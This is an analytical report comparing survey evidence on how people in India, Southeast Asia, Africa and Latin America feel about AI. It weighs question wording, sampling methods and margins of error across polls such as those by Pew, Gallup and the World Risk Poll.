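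Gallup's yes/no questions are also open to acquiescence bias, but much of it cancels out because Gallup asks about both positive and negative emotions. If a is the share who say yes regardless of the question, h the share who are really hopeful and w the share who are really worried, the published difference is (1 − a) × (h − w). Acquiescence makes the difference smaller but can't change its sign, so it doesn't explain why positive feelings lead in 34 countries. A bias toward pleasant answers could explain it. If people are more willing to say they are hopeful than worried because it seems more polite, the lead would be larger in countries where politeness toward interviewers matters most. Pew's question has no statement to agree with, so acquiescence hardly affects it, which is one reason to trust Pew's format more when comparing countries.

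### What might explain the gap

The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* notes that the countries most sceptical of AI have more in common with each other than the most enthusiastic ones do, which are South Korea, India, Israel and Nigeria. No single explanation proposed so far accounts for all four.

People in richer countries worry more about AI in Pew's surveys, but people in poorer countries worried more in the 2021 World Risk Poll. Both results could be right if worry is high in the poorest countries, which Pew doesn't cover, lower in middle-income countries, and high again in some rich ones. A simpler possibility is that the two polls measured different things, one before ChatGPT and the other after. Income can't fully explain the differences, because Japan and South Korea are rich and their people are fairly unworried.

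Lloyd's Register Foundation also points to religion, which tends to matter more in poorer countries. Among people who said religion was important in their daily lives, 32% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 48% of everyone else. Among Americans, the figures were 25% and 43%. But most Nigerians and Indians are religious, and few of them told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI. Religion may affect what people expect of robots that think for themselves more than how they feel about AI in daily life.

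People who have seen new technology arrive along with rising living standards may expect the same of AI. A Pew survey of 36 countries released in January 2025 fits this idea. Large majorities in France and the United States expected today's children to be worse off financially than their parents, while Indians and Indonesians were mostly hopeful. Japan fits badly, since the Japanese are very pessimistic about their children's finances but not especially worried about AI. Nobody appears to have tested whether the people who expect their children to be better off are also the ones who are optimistic about AI, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

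Within countries, people who use AI more or know more about it are usually more positive about it. Gault reports that frequent users in Gallup's data were generally more trusting and more hopeful. Diego-Rosell cautions that the direction of cause and effect is unknown, because people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it.

Between countries, the pattern in Pew's data reverses. Across the 25 countries in the 2025 survey, those where more people had heard a lot about AI tended to have a larger share who were mainly concerned about it, though the relationship is weak (a correlation of about 0.36, on a scale from −1 to 1). The American trend looks similar. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the concerned share grew from 38% in late 2022 to 50% in June 2025. Awareness rose most over the same years.

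Awareness of AI can go with optimism within a country and with concern when countries are compared. Within a country, the people who know the most about AI are often young and educated, and gain the most from it. As awareness spreads through a whole country, people who gain nothing from AI may also hear more warnings about it. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, links awareness to pessimism about jobs in particular, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). If this is right, concern in India and Africa will rise as awareness spreads.

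People who expect their government to control AI have less reason to worry about it. In Pew's 2025 results, countries where more people trust their own country to regulate AI tend to have fewer people who are mainly concerned about it. The correlation is about −0.5, stronger than the one for awareness. It falls to about −0.4 without India, which has the highest trust (89%) and one of the lowest levels of concern. Greece has the lowest trust (22%) and high concern. Australia and Nigeria are clear exceptions. In Australia, 65% trust their country to regulate AI and 49% are mainly concerned, while in Nigeria the shares are 46% and 24%.

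A correlation of −0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries. It doesn't show that trust reduces worry, since people who are generally satisfied with their country may give positive answers to both questions. For most countries, researchers could check whether the people who trust more are also the ones who worry less. They can't do this for the United States, because Pew asked Americans about trust in March and about their feelings in June, and Pew Research Center (2025) explains that it can't directly compare the two samples.

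Diego-Rosell suggests that, conversely, people may carry stress and worry over to AI in places where those emotions are already high. This seems a reasonable explanation for the results in Egypt and Palestine, though Gallup's data can't separate feelings about AI from feelings about everything else.

In most countries Pew surveyed, adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap was widest in Greece (59% of the older group and 18% of the younger) and fairly small in the United States. Africa, India and much of Southeast Asia have younger populations than Europe, so they would be less worried on average even if people of the same age felt the same everywhere.

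To see how much age could matter, suppose that in every country 25% of adults under 35 are mainly concerned about AI, along with 35% of those aged 35 to 49 and 45% of those aged 50 and over. About 39% of all adults would be concerned in a country with Italy's age structure, where more than half of adults are 50 or over, compared with about 32% in a country as young as Nigeria. That difference of about 7 points is as large as the gap between Pew's Western and non-Western medians. If the youngest and oldest groups differed by 10 points instead of 20, age would explain only about half as much.

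Age explains little of the contrast between the United States and India. On the same assumptions, India's younger population accounts for about 3 of the 31 points. The gap in attitudes between young and old may also be shrinking. АПН reports that the recent growth in concern comes from young people, most visibly in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. If young people in Africa and India follow, their countries will lose any advantage in optimism that they now get from having younger populations.

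## What do people in India and Southeast Asia think of AI?

Surveys find different attitudes to AI in India, Indonesia and the Philippines, though people who call Asians optimistic about AI often have India and Southeast Asia in mind as well as China. Most Indians are neither mainly worried nor mainly excited, Indonesians are about as worried as the Dutch, and Filipinos seem to be more worried than either.

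### Concern and excitement in India

In Pew's 2025 survey, Indians who were either mainly concerned or mainly excited about AI were split about evenly. Concern led by 3 points, too little to mean much. With 1,000 interviews and a design effect of 2, the margin of error on the difference between the two answers is about 5 points, and it would still be 3 points with 3,000 interviews.

India's position looks similar in 2026. It is not on АПН's list of countries that leaned toward excitement, so at least as many Indians were concerned as excited. It is also not among the four countries where half of adults or more were mainly concerned, so probably no more than half of Indians were. This range is too wide to show whether concern has grown since 2025.

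The awareness figures are more exact. The table compares Pew's 2025 results for India with the 2026 results in Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries* (2026), as percentages of all adults. The 2026 figure for "no answer" is 100% minus the other figures.

| India | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heard a lot about AI | 14 | 13 |
| Heard a little | 32 | 29 |
| Heard nothing | 35 | 39 |
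| No answer | 19 | 19 |

Measured awareness of AI in India did not grow, and the small fall could be chance. The share who had heard a lot about AI was 13%, with a margin of error of about 3 points, which rules out the 21% that India would have reached at the American pace of the early 2020s. A change in the question's wording, like the one Pew made in the United States, could still have hidden a small increase.

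Indians were also often unsure about more specific questions. In 2026, 35% did not know how AI would affect the number of jobs in India, compared with a median of 25% across the 37 countries. But 39% were unsure whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, close to the median of 36%.

About 62% of Indian adults gave a definite forecast about AI and jobs, but only 42% said they had heard of AI. At least a fifth therefore gave a forecast without having heard of it, as some did when asked how they felt about AI.

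### How views differ within India

Internet use is closely linked to awareness of AI in India, and men are slightly more aware than women, according to BOOM. Younger people are also more aware. In 2025, 19% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% of all adults. Since under-35s make up a little over two-fifths of Indian adults, the share among people aged 35 and over must have been about 10%.

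It is harder to tell which Indians are worried. Across the countries in the 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that older people, women, people with less education and people who use the internet less were more likely to be mainly concerned. In India, many people in these groups probably gave no answer, which can make the groups appear less concerned than others.

Suppose 60% of Indians with little schooling answer the question, and 30% of those who answer are mainly concerned. The published figure for this group would be 18%. If 90% of graduates answer and 22% of those are mainly concerned, their published figure would be 20%. Graduates would look slightly more worried, even though a smaller share of those who answered were worried. Comparisons between groups of Indians should therefore take into account what share of each group answered.

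The same problem affects the age differences in 2026. Business Standard reports that 33% of Indians under 35 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. Older Indians may be less worried about jobs, or they may just be more likely to have no view. If half of the older group and a quarter of the younger group had no view, the shares among those with a view would be nearly equal, at 40% and 44%.

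Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, reports online polling in which concern about AI rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country surveyed. Excitement rose by 2 points. Online polls mostly reach better-connected Indians, so the increase in concern, if real, may have started among the people most exposed to AI. Pew's figures could confirm this only if they were split between frequent internet users and everyone else for both years.

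### Do Indians expect AI to help or harm?

Southern Asia as a whole leaned toward expecting harm from AI in the 2021 World Risk Poll. India has about 70% of the region's people, so the regional result mostly reflects Indians' answers if the poll weights regional results by population, as it does its global results.

Suppose that in India the share expecting help was 5 points larger than the share expecting harm. For the region to lean toward harm, the harm share in the other countries would then have to be larger by more than

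0.70 × 5 / 0.30 ≈ 12 points

That is possible, but it seems likelier that Indians also leaned toward harm, or were about evenly divided.

Pew's survey of late 2019 and early 2020 was much more positive, with 67% of Indians saying that the development of AI had been a good thing for society. Differences between the two questions could explain much of the gap. Pew's question was about the past and described AI as computer systems that imitate human behavior, while the World Risk Poll's was about the future and mentioned robots. Someone could easily think computers have been good for India and still be afraid of robots that make their own decisions.

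The 67% figure also can't show that Indians have since become less enthusiastic. Someone can think AI is good for society without being more excited than concerned about its use in daily life, and Pew has not repeated the earlier question in its recent international surveys.

### Surveys by Indian institutions

All of these figures come from organizations based in the United States or Europe. No Indian institution appears to have published a national probability survey of attitudes to AI. The organization best placed to run one is probably Lokniti, a research program at the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies in Delhi, known for its election studies. Lokniti draws voters at random from the electoral rolls and interviews them at home. The rolls miss some people, such as recent migrants who have not registered at their new address, but they include people who have never been online.

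Lokniti's national election studies have included around 20,000 voters. An AI survey of that size would include about 1,000 people from a state with 5% of the population, enough for a margin of error of 4 or 5 points. Researchers could then compare Kerala with Bihar, which has far lower literacy and internet use. They could also publish separate results for people who have and haven't heard of AI.

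### Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sri Lanka

Pew's 2026 survey was its first on AI to include India's neighbors Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Bangladeshis leaned only slightly toward excitement over concern, because at least four in five were equally excited and concerned or gave no answer. The share who were equally excited and concerned would be roughly 55% if Bangladeshis declined to answer about as often as Indians did in 2025, and about 30% if they declined twice as often.

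Pakistan and Sri Lanka are not on АПН's list of countries that leaned toward excitement about AI, so at least as many people there were concerned as excited. АПН reports that 24% of Pakistanis expected AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor, the highest share in any of the 37 countries surveyed and twice India's 12%. But more Pakistanis expected AI to widen the gap than to narrow it, and the same was true in every other country.

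Pakistan and India are similar in many ways that might affect attitudes to AI, including low average income and large rural populations. Pew interviewed people face to face in both countries, so the interview method probably doesn't explain the difference. Pakistanis who knew little about AI may have chosen the hopeful answer more often, while Indians who knew little about it may have said they were unsure. The share of Pakistanis who were unsure would help to test this.

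### Indonesia

Indonesia is the only Southeast Asian country in Pew's 2025 survey. Of the Indonesians Pew interviewed face to face, 32% were mainly concerned about AI, 14% were mainly excited, 49% felt both equally and 5% gave no answer. The 18-point gap between concern and excitement is well outside its margin of error of about 6 points.

Pew Research Center's results for the Netherlands were almost the same as for Indonesia: 34% mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 48% both. The Indonesian figures were also close to the medians for all 25 countries. Diego-Rosell counts the Dutch among the most worried people in Gallup's survey, but people rarely cite the Netherlands as an example of pessimism. When people cite Indonesia, it is almost always as an example of optimism.

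In Indonesia, 43% of adults had heard nothing about AI, compared with 10% in the Netherlands. Indonesians' answers may therefore change more as people learn about it.

Indonesians were more likely than Indians to have heard of AI, but they were also more worried and less excited about it. Among people who gave an answer, 34% of Indonesians and 26% of Indians were mainly concerned, while 15% of Indonesians and 22% of Indians were mainly excited. In 2026, Indonesia was again not among the countries that leaned toward excitement.

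### Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines

Worry about AI varies widely across Southeast Asia. The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026) gives "net worried" scores for several countries, which are probably the share of people who are worried minus the share who are not. The Malaysian figure covers about 1,000 people and comes from Central Force Insights, a local firm that supplies data to Gallup International, an association of polling firms unconnected with the American company Gallup. The table compares these scores with the share of people who were concerned minus the share who were excited in Pew's 2025 survey.

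| Country | Net worried score, 2026 | Pew 2025, concerned minus excited |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | +61 | – |
| Indonesia | +36 | +18 |
| Malaysia | +9 | – |
| Thailand | +2 | – |
| Australia | −21 | +36 |
| Japan | −23 | +12 |

The scores conflict sharply with Pew's results for Australia, where people were among the most concerned about AI in both 2025 and 2026. The net worried score may measure something narrower, such as whether people fear for their own jobs. The Star reports it alongside other findings on job concerns in Malaysia. Australians could expect AI to do a lot of damage without expecting to lose their own jobs to it.

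It is also unclear whether the firms in each country sampled people at random. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how worried people are, though they are more useful for ranking countries within Southeast Asia. The 59-point difference between the Philippines and Thailand is too large to come from sampling error alone.

The region's overall score is +27, which is the simple average of the four Southeast Asian scores in the table (61, 36, 9 and 2). If The Star calculated it that way, Malaysia counts as much as Indonesia, which has about eight times as many people. Weighting the four countries by population would raise the score to about +35. With either method, the Philippines and Indonesia account for nearly all of the worry.

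Filipinos may be worried because many of them do work that chatbots can increasingly do. Call centers and other outsourcing companies employ well over a million people in the Philippines, and much of their work is answering questions and processing documents. Social Weather Stations, a Philippine research institute, regularly interviews national samples face to face, so it could test this explanation by comparing outsourcing workers' families with other households.

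Malaysians are more divided, and many are positive and worried at the same time. According to Xinhua's *Ipsos study finds a majority of Malaysians see AI use positively* (2026), 70% of about 500 Malaysians in an online poll thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 73% feared that AI would cause significant job losses, so at least 43% held both views. In Pew's 2026 survey, concern was at least as common as excitement in Malaysia.

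Singapore is much richer than its neighbors, and more of its people know about AI. It is the only country in South or Southeast Asia on АПН's list of places where more than half of adults had heard a lot about AI in 2026. In Pew's survey of late 2019 and early 2020, 72% of Singaporeans called the development of AI good for society, slightly more than in India. But in 2026 Singaporeans did not lean toward excitement either.

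Young adults in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia were more likely than older people to expect AI to take jobs, as in India, according to The News International. The pattern holds across countries with very different incomes and levels of awareness of AI. Older people knowing too little to answer is unlikely to be the only reason, because most Singaporeans have heard of AI.

### The Cambridge analysis of Southeast Asia

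In the World Risk Poll, 36% of men and 30% of women in Southeast Asia thought AI would mostly benefit people over the next 20 years, compared with 42% and 35% worldwide (Roupakia 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia*). Roupakia works with a University of Cambridge policy project funded by Lloyd's Register Foundation, which also commissions the poll.

Roupakia concludes that Southeast Asia has a "cautious or uncertain outlook toward AI". "Uncertain" is probably the better word. The region had a low share of hopeful people, but it was not among the four most worried regions in 2021. Many people there may have answered "no opinion" or "don't know", as 30% did worldwide.

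The comparison with the world average also makes Southeast Asia look more unusual than it is. The figures most likely come from the 2021 round, in which 57% of people in Eastern Asia expected AI to mostly help. Eastern Asia has about 23% of the world's people aged 15 and over, and China accounts for most of them. The average of the two world figures is 38.5%. Without Eastern Asia, the share for the rest of the world would be about

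(38.5 − 0.23 × 57) / 0.77 ≈ 33%

The two Southeast Asian figures also average 33%. Southeast Asians were therefore about as hopeful as people elsewhere outside Eastern Asia, and the gap that Roupakia describes comes mainly from China and its neighbors.

The difference between men and women was 6 points in Southeast Asia and 7 points worldwide, so women in the region were not unusually cautious. Women may have been more likely than men to expect harm, or more likely to have no opinion. The distinction matters for the Cambridge project because better information might help people who are unsure, but people who expect harm may want stronger rules.

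The regional figures can't guide policy in any one country. Indonesia has about two-fifths of Southeast Asia's population, so its answers affect the regional figure far more than Malaysia's or Singapore's. If the net worried scores are even roughly right, a regional average poorly reflects opinion in both Thailand and the Philippines.

### Is any of these countries optimistic?

Stanford HAI's evidence of optimism in Southeast Asia includes the finding that more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to profoundly change their lives in the next three to five years. But a call center worker who expects to lose their job to AI would also agree that it will profoundly change their life.

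Gallup's 2026 results offer better evidence of optimism. Among the first 37 countries, positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in every South or Southeast Asian country. But the same was true in all but three of the 37, so this doesn't distinguish Asian countries from most others.

Gallup's interviewers are unlikely to explain its more positive results. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists Gallup as one of three organizations that directed interviews for Pew's 2026 survey, so Gallup helped collect Pew's more negative answers in the same year. This suggests that the difference comes more from the questions than from the interviewers.

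On Pew's question, few people in India and Bangladesh are mainly concerned about AI, and this is the only reason the two countries come closest to the popular image of Asian optimism. A larger share of South Koreans, who are much richer and know more about AI, were mainly excited (22% in 2025 and 21% in 2026).

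## What do people in Africa think of AI?

Survey results from Africa seem to contradict each other. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, Eastern Africa was the region of the world most fearful of AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, Ghana and Nigeria were among the few countries where more people were excited about AI than concerned. The contradiction is smaller than it looks because the surveys used very different questions, and because the most fearful countries in 2021 were in the east of the continent, while Ghana and Nigeria are in the west. But Ghanaians also leaned toward fear in 2021, so these differences don't fully explain the reversal.

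### Results for Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa

Percentages in the table are of everyone interviewed. "Region" marks a figure that covers Central and Western Africa (in Nigeria's row) or Southern Africa (in South Africa's row).

| | 2021: mostly help | 2021: mostly harm | 2025: more excited | 2025: more concerned | 2025: equally both | 2025: no answer | 2026: more excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
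| Kenya | 19 | 57 | 17 | 31 | 43 | 10 | – |
| Nigeria | 30 (region) | 37 (region) | 20 | 24 | 36 | 20 | 25 |
| Ghana | 28 | 47 | – | – | – | – | 27 |
| South Africa | 24 (region) | 37 (region) | 18 | 30 | 42 | 10 | – |

The 2021 figures are from the World Risk Poll. Lloyd's Register Foundation placed the poll's questions in the Gallup World Poll, which selects people at random. Gallup interviewed 1,003 people in Kenya in July 2021. Tech Labari's *New Documentary Explores Artificial Intelligence Concerns and Innovations in Ghana* reports the 2021 figures for Ghana. The 2025 figures are from Pew Research Center, which interviewed adults face to face in all three African countries it covered. АПН reports the 2026 figures, which are also from Pew.

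The Southern African figure is probably close to South Africa's own, because nearly nine in ten people in the region live in South Africa. Nigeria has a little over a third of its region's people, so the regional figure is a rougher guide to opinion in Nigeria.

In 2025, more people were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited about it in Kenya (by 14 points) and South Africa (by 12). Both gaps are about twice the margin of error for such a difference. Concern also led in Nigeria, but by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error. Another 20% of Nigerians gave no answer. If all of them had been mainly concerned, concern would have led by 24 points, and if all had been mainly excited, excitement would have led by 16.

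In 2026, more people in Ghana and Nigeria were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. At most 26% of Ghanaians and 24% of Nigerians were mainly concerned, so at least 47% of Ghanaians and 51% of Nigerians were equally excited and concerned or gave no answer. Kenya and South Africa are not on АПН's list of countries that leaned toward excitement, so concern was probably still at least as common as excitement there.

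### Did the surveys describe different countries?

Geography explains some of the contrast. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Eastern Africa is not ready to accept artificial intelligence* reports that the shares of people expecting mostly harm were highest in the region in Tanzania (62%), Kenya (57%) and Uganda (57%). No more than 25% in any of these countries expected mostly help. In Ghana, the share expecting mostly harm exceeded the share expecting mostly help by 19 points, compared with 38 points in Kenya. In Pew's 2025 results, Kenyans also leaned further toward concern than Nigerians.

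Among internet users in 2021, 62% in Central and Western Africa were very worried that someone would steal their personal information online, compared with 54% in Eastern Africa. West Africans' more relaxed attitude therefore seems to be specific to AI, and nobody has explained it.

Both surveys covered Ghana, so geography can't explain the difference in its results. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AI saving lives and languages in Ghana* describes how the charity sent the journalist Sophia Smith Galer there to find out why Ghanaians were "especially worried" about AI. Worry was common even though Google had opened its first African AI lab in Ghana in 2019. Five years after the poll, more Ghanaians were excited than concerned about AI.

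### Did the questions produce the difference?

The 2021 question described AI as thinking machines or robots and offered a choice between help and harm. Pew's question used a milder description and offered a middle answer, which 43% of Kenyans chose. On the 2021 question, many of those Kenyans would have had to choose between help and harm or decline to give an opinion.

One way to allow for the middle answer is to look only at people who took a side and calculate what share of them were negative. For Kenya the figures are

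57 / (19 + 57) = 75% in 2021 and 31 / (17 + 31) = 65% in 2025.

The next table does the same for the other African countries in Pew's 2025 survey, again using regional figures for 2021, and for five rich countries.

| | Negative share in 2021 | Negative share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17 | 64 |
| South Korea | 18 | 42 |
| Sweden | 19 | 58 |
| Germany | 25 | 63 |
| United States | 52 | 83 |
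| Nigeria | 55 (region) | 55 |
| South Africa | 61 (region) | 63 |
| Kenya | 75 | 65 |

The negative share rose by 24 to 47 points in the rich countries, hardly moved in Nigeria and South Africa, and fell by 10 points in Kenya. Africans went from among the most fearful to among the less worried mainly because answers in rich countries became more negative. Some of that shift is real, since Pew repeatedly asked Americans the same question and found that concern rose after 2022, but the change of question also explains part of it. Four of the five rich countries were also among the ten most hopeful in the world in 2021, so their answers had more room to become more negative than more positive.

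The difference in wording between Pew's question and the World Risk Poll's could have opposite effects in different countries, which may be why the share of negative answers did not rise in Kenya. A German in 2021 had probably read about AI and could disregard the World Risk Poll's mention of robots. A Kenyan who had never heard of AI had only the poll's one-sentence description, and machines that make their own decisions alarmed many Kenyans. In the same poll, 81% of them said they would not feel safe in a car without a human driver, compared with 65% of people worldwide. Pew's example of recognizing speech or pictures is much less frightening. Changing from one description to the other would make Kenyans look less afraid even if none of them had changed their mind.

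In Ghana, the share of people with a negative view of AI fell by more than 13 points, from 63% in 2021 to less than 50% in 2026. Kenya's share may have fallen by about as much between 2021 and 2025, but it did not drop below 50% because it started higher.

### Did people change their minds?

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2021 and 2025 surveys, and Africans who tried it may have found it less threatening than the robots they had imagined. The World Risk Poll offers some indirect support. Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of people without it. Schooling alone doesn't explain this difference. Among people with primary education or less, 34% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of those in this group who had internet access.

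Sarah Cumbers, then director of evidence and insight at Lloyd's Register Foundation, attributed Eastern Africa's fear partly to a lack of such exposure. Only 29% of people in the region had used the internet in the previous 30 days. Kenya doesn't fit this explanation well. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 29% of the poorest fifth of Kenyans and 71% of the richest fifth had used the internet. The average across all five fifths is about 48%, far above the regional figure, yet Kenyans were more likely to expect harm than people in the region as a whole.

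The spread of internet access also can't account for much of the change in Ghana. If the share of Ghanaians online had grown by 20 points, and each new user had become as hopeful as existing users, the hopeful share would have risen by only about

0.20 × (44 − 28) ≈ 3 points.

Using a chatbot may change people's minds more than getting online does, but nobody has measured this in an African probability sample.

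The World Risk Poll asked its question in 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Pew asked Nigerians its question about excitement and concern in 2025 and 2026. The share who were mainly excited rose from 20% to 25%, while the share who were mainly concerned did not rise. With about 1,000 interviews each year, the margin of error on the change is about 5 points, so the increase may reflect a modest warming toward AI, but it could just about be chance.

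The change of question probably produced most of the apparent reversal, though opinion probably also softened somewhat. Repeating the 2021 question in Ghana and Kenya would show how much it softened. Generalizing about the whole continent also calls for caution, because Egypt, in North Africa, was one of only three countries in Gallup's 2026 survey where positive feelings did not outnumber negative ones.

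### Which Africans are most worried?

In Kenya in 2021, men were more hopeful about AI than women were. Among men, 25% expected AI to mostly help and 53% expected it to mostly harm, compared with 13% and 61% among women. The 12-point difference in the share expecting help is too large to be chance, but the 8-point difference in the share expecting harm is about the size of the margin of error for two groups of 500 people. Women were only slightly more likely than men to have no opinion (25% and 21%), so their lower hope reflects expecting harm at least as much as having no opinion.

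Four years later, Poushter and colleagues found that attitudes to AI differed by sex, age, schooling and internet use across 25 countries. These differences probably hold in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa too, but there they are hard to separate from differences in who had heard of AI and who was willing to answer.

Willingness to answer questions about AI can differ a lot between countries. In 2025, 39% of Nigerians and 52% of Kenyans did not say that they had heard of AI. Yet 20% of Nigerians declined to describe their feelings about it, compared with 10% of Kenyans. So at least 19% of Nigerian adults and 42% of Kenyan adults described feelings about AI without having said they had heard of it. These minimums are about half of the Nigerians who had not said they had heard of AI and about four-fifths of the Kenyans.

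Part of the difference between the two countries may therefore come from how people respond to interviewers. Kenyans who had just learned what AI was gave an answer, often a worried or mixed one, while similar Nigerians said they didn't know. Pew could check this by comparing only people who had heard of AI. If it interviewed 1,000 people in each country, that would leave about 480 Kenyans and 610 Nigerians, enough to detect a difference of about 9 percentage points.

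### What has Afrobarometer asked?

Afrobarometer is best placed to fill these gaps, but it appears never to have asked Africans what they think of AI in its survey rounds. It has asked about the technology people need to use AI, and in late 2024 it ran a separate telephone survey on digital life in Angola, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania.

Afrobarometer's *Africans are increasingly online* (2026) gives these averages for the seven countries:

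- 84% of adults who access internet content do so every day or a few times a week, and 85% mainly use a mobile phone.
- 82% regularly get news from social media, while 51% get it from other internet sites.
- 52% worry about the security of their personal information online, and 81% think phones are more vulnerable to harmful activity than computers.
- 32% are somewhat or very familiar with tools for protecting their privacy. Strong passwords are common (72%), but only 33% use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

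Most people learn about online safety from friends and family (62%) or social media (60%), and only 29% learn about it at work. Africans probably hear about AI in similar ways, but that is a guess based on answers about online safety.

The 84% figure covers only people who are already online and can be reached by a telephone survey. Quoting it as a share of all Africans would greatly overstate how many could use a chatbot today.

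Afrobarometer has been working on digital questions with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian policy institute. Joseph Asunka, Afrobarometer's chief executive, and Dianna English, who directs programs at CIGI, explain the partnership's purpose in *Connected and Concerned*. They argue that African citizens should help shape the rules for new technology from the start, and that Afrobarometer's data can show governments what citizens want. They hope to inform policies including the African Union's continental AI strategy.

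Their evidence shows only that people who depend on phones for banking worry about whether those phones are safe, which matters for mobile money and online public services. The African Union can't use it to judge whether Ghanaians would accept AI in hospitals or whether Kenyans still fear AI. Afrobarometer interviews people face to face in around 40 countries, so adding two or three questions on AI to a regular round could begin to answer that.

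### The Africa.com poll

Without such data, polls with much weaker samples have shaped public impressions of African attitudes. *How Africans Are Embracing AI* reports one such poll, by the news and business website Africa.com, from about May 2025, soon after Pew's interviews. Of its 1,261 respondents, 78% thought AI would have a positive impact on Africa. Africa.com does not explain how it recruited them, but they were probably readers who chose to take part.

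The respondents were very unlike the African public, as 94% had a college degree and 94% had heard or read a lot about AI. Africa.com describes them as well-informed professionals and thought leaders and acknowledges that they are not typical, but its article concludes that "Africans" are overwhelmingly optimistic. It also says their education is similar to that of Pew's American respondents, though well over half of American adults have no bachelor's degree and Pew weights its sample to reflect this.

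Africa.com's poll used Pew's question about excitement and concern over AI, so the results can be compared. In the Africa.com poll, 65% of respondents were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited. Respondents from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa made up 47% of the sample. Combining Pew's results for those three countries in the same proportions gives about 19% more excited and 28% more concerned.

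Knowledge of AI alone probably can't explain a difference of that size. In South Korea, where excitement was among the highest in Pew's 2025 survey, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited. The share among Africa.com's respondents was 26 points higher, most likely because people who like AI are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

The poll still shows what highly educated, connected Africans worry about. The most common concern among respondents was job losses (45%), followed by ethics (38%) and lack of transparency (32%). Some also worried that AI trained mostly on Western data would repeat stereotypes about Africa.

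### The ten-country youth survey

Restless Development, a charity that works with young people, ran the 2026 Youth AI Survey with researchers at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge. The survey covered 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in eight African countries (Angola, Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe) and in India and Nepal, with the United Kingdom for comparison. *What Will AI Do for Us?* (Anna Barford, Anthony Mugeere and Giulia Occhini, allAfrica, 2026) reports that nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education and learning.

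Barford, Mugeere and Occhini don't explain how they found the respondents, and some of the answers suggest that the sample was unusually well connected. The most common AI tool was Meta AI, followed by Anthropic's Claude. Two-thirds of respondents used AI every day, whereas a year earlier almost half of Kenyan adults had heard nothing about it. The respondents' youth and a year of rapid growth in AI use could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

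The country samples are also small, averaging about 170 people (1,864 across eleven countries). Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points, or more than 10 for women alone. The researchers analyzed the tone of the answers and found the most positive ones in Tanzania and Zambia, where young women were more positive than young men. Yet Tanzania was one of the most fearful countries in the 2021 World Risk Poll. Young Tanzanians may well differ from their parents, but a sample this small and of unknown origin cannot show that attitudes in the country have changed.

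Comparisons between respondents are somewhat more reliable than the overall percentages, since everyone within a country was recruited the same way. People who used AI more often tended to worry about it more, especially about who owns their data and how powerful AI companies have become. Gallup found instead that frequent users are more hopeful. Both findings could be true, because a person can find AI useful every day and also discover reasons to worry by using it.

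Young men were more likely than young women to say they knew a lot about AI (38% and 23%), and in most of the ten poorer countries women were more concerned. Respondents also complained that AI tools work badly in African languages. One Ugandan said AI was very poor at the spelling and grammar of Luganda, the country's most widely spoken indigenous language, and a Zimbabwean student made a similar point about Shona.

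Even in this well-connected group, more than half of respondents in every African country surveyed except Nigeria said that high data costs limited their use of AI, according to the same article in Stuff. People the survey didn't reach probably face higher barriers.

News coverage tends to drop these qualifications. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa*, for example, reports a different poll in which 92% of Nigerians and Ghanaians called AI important in their daily lives. Restless Development's *Youth AI Survey 2026 Launch Webinar Event Overview* describes plans to share the youth survey's findings with policymakers, funders and technology companies to influence their decisions, and to explore a second wave in more countries. Asking the same questions of a random sample of young adults in even one of those countries would show how widely others their age share the volunteers' enthusiasm.

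## What do people in Latin America think of AI?

Latin Americans are more worried about AI than Indians and somewhat more worried than Indonesians, Kenyans or South Africans. Brazilians are as worried as Americans. The region therefore doesn't fit the idea that people in developing countries welcome AI. The best evidence covers only three countries, because most other surveys in the region asked about robots or AI use, or relied on volunteers.

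### Brazil, Argentina and Mexico

The table uses Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) to compare answers from face-to-face interviews in these countries with those of Americans.

| | More concerned | More excited | Equally both | No answer | More concerned, of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 10 | 38 | 1 | 51 |
| Brazil | 48 | 10 | 37 | 5 | 51 |
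| Argentina | 39 | 13 | 41 | 6 | 41 |
| Mexico | 35 | 13 | 47 | 6 | 37 |

About half of adults in both Brazil and the United States told Pew Research Center they were mainly concerned about AI. The two countries' answers were almost identical, although Brazil's income per person is about an eighth of the American figure and the share of Brazilians who had heard a lot about AI was less than half the American share. The other countries where about half of adults were mainly concerned were Italy, Australia and Greece, all high-income.

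In Argentina, 39% of people were mainly concerned about AI, the same share as in Britain and Spain. In Mexico, 35% were, the same as in France. The 13-point difference between Brazil and Mexico is about twice the margin of error. Awareness doesn't explain the difference, because it was similar in both countries: 69% of Brazilians and 72% of Mexicans had heard at least a little about AI.

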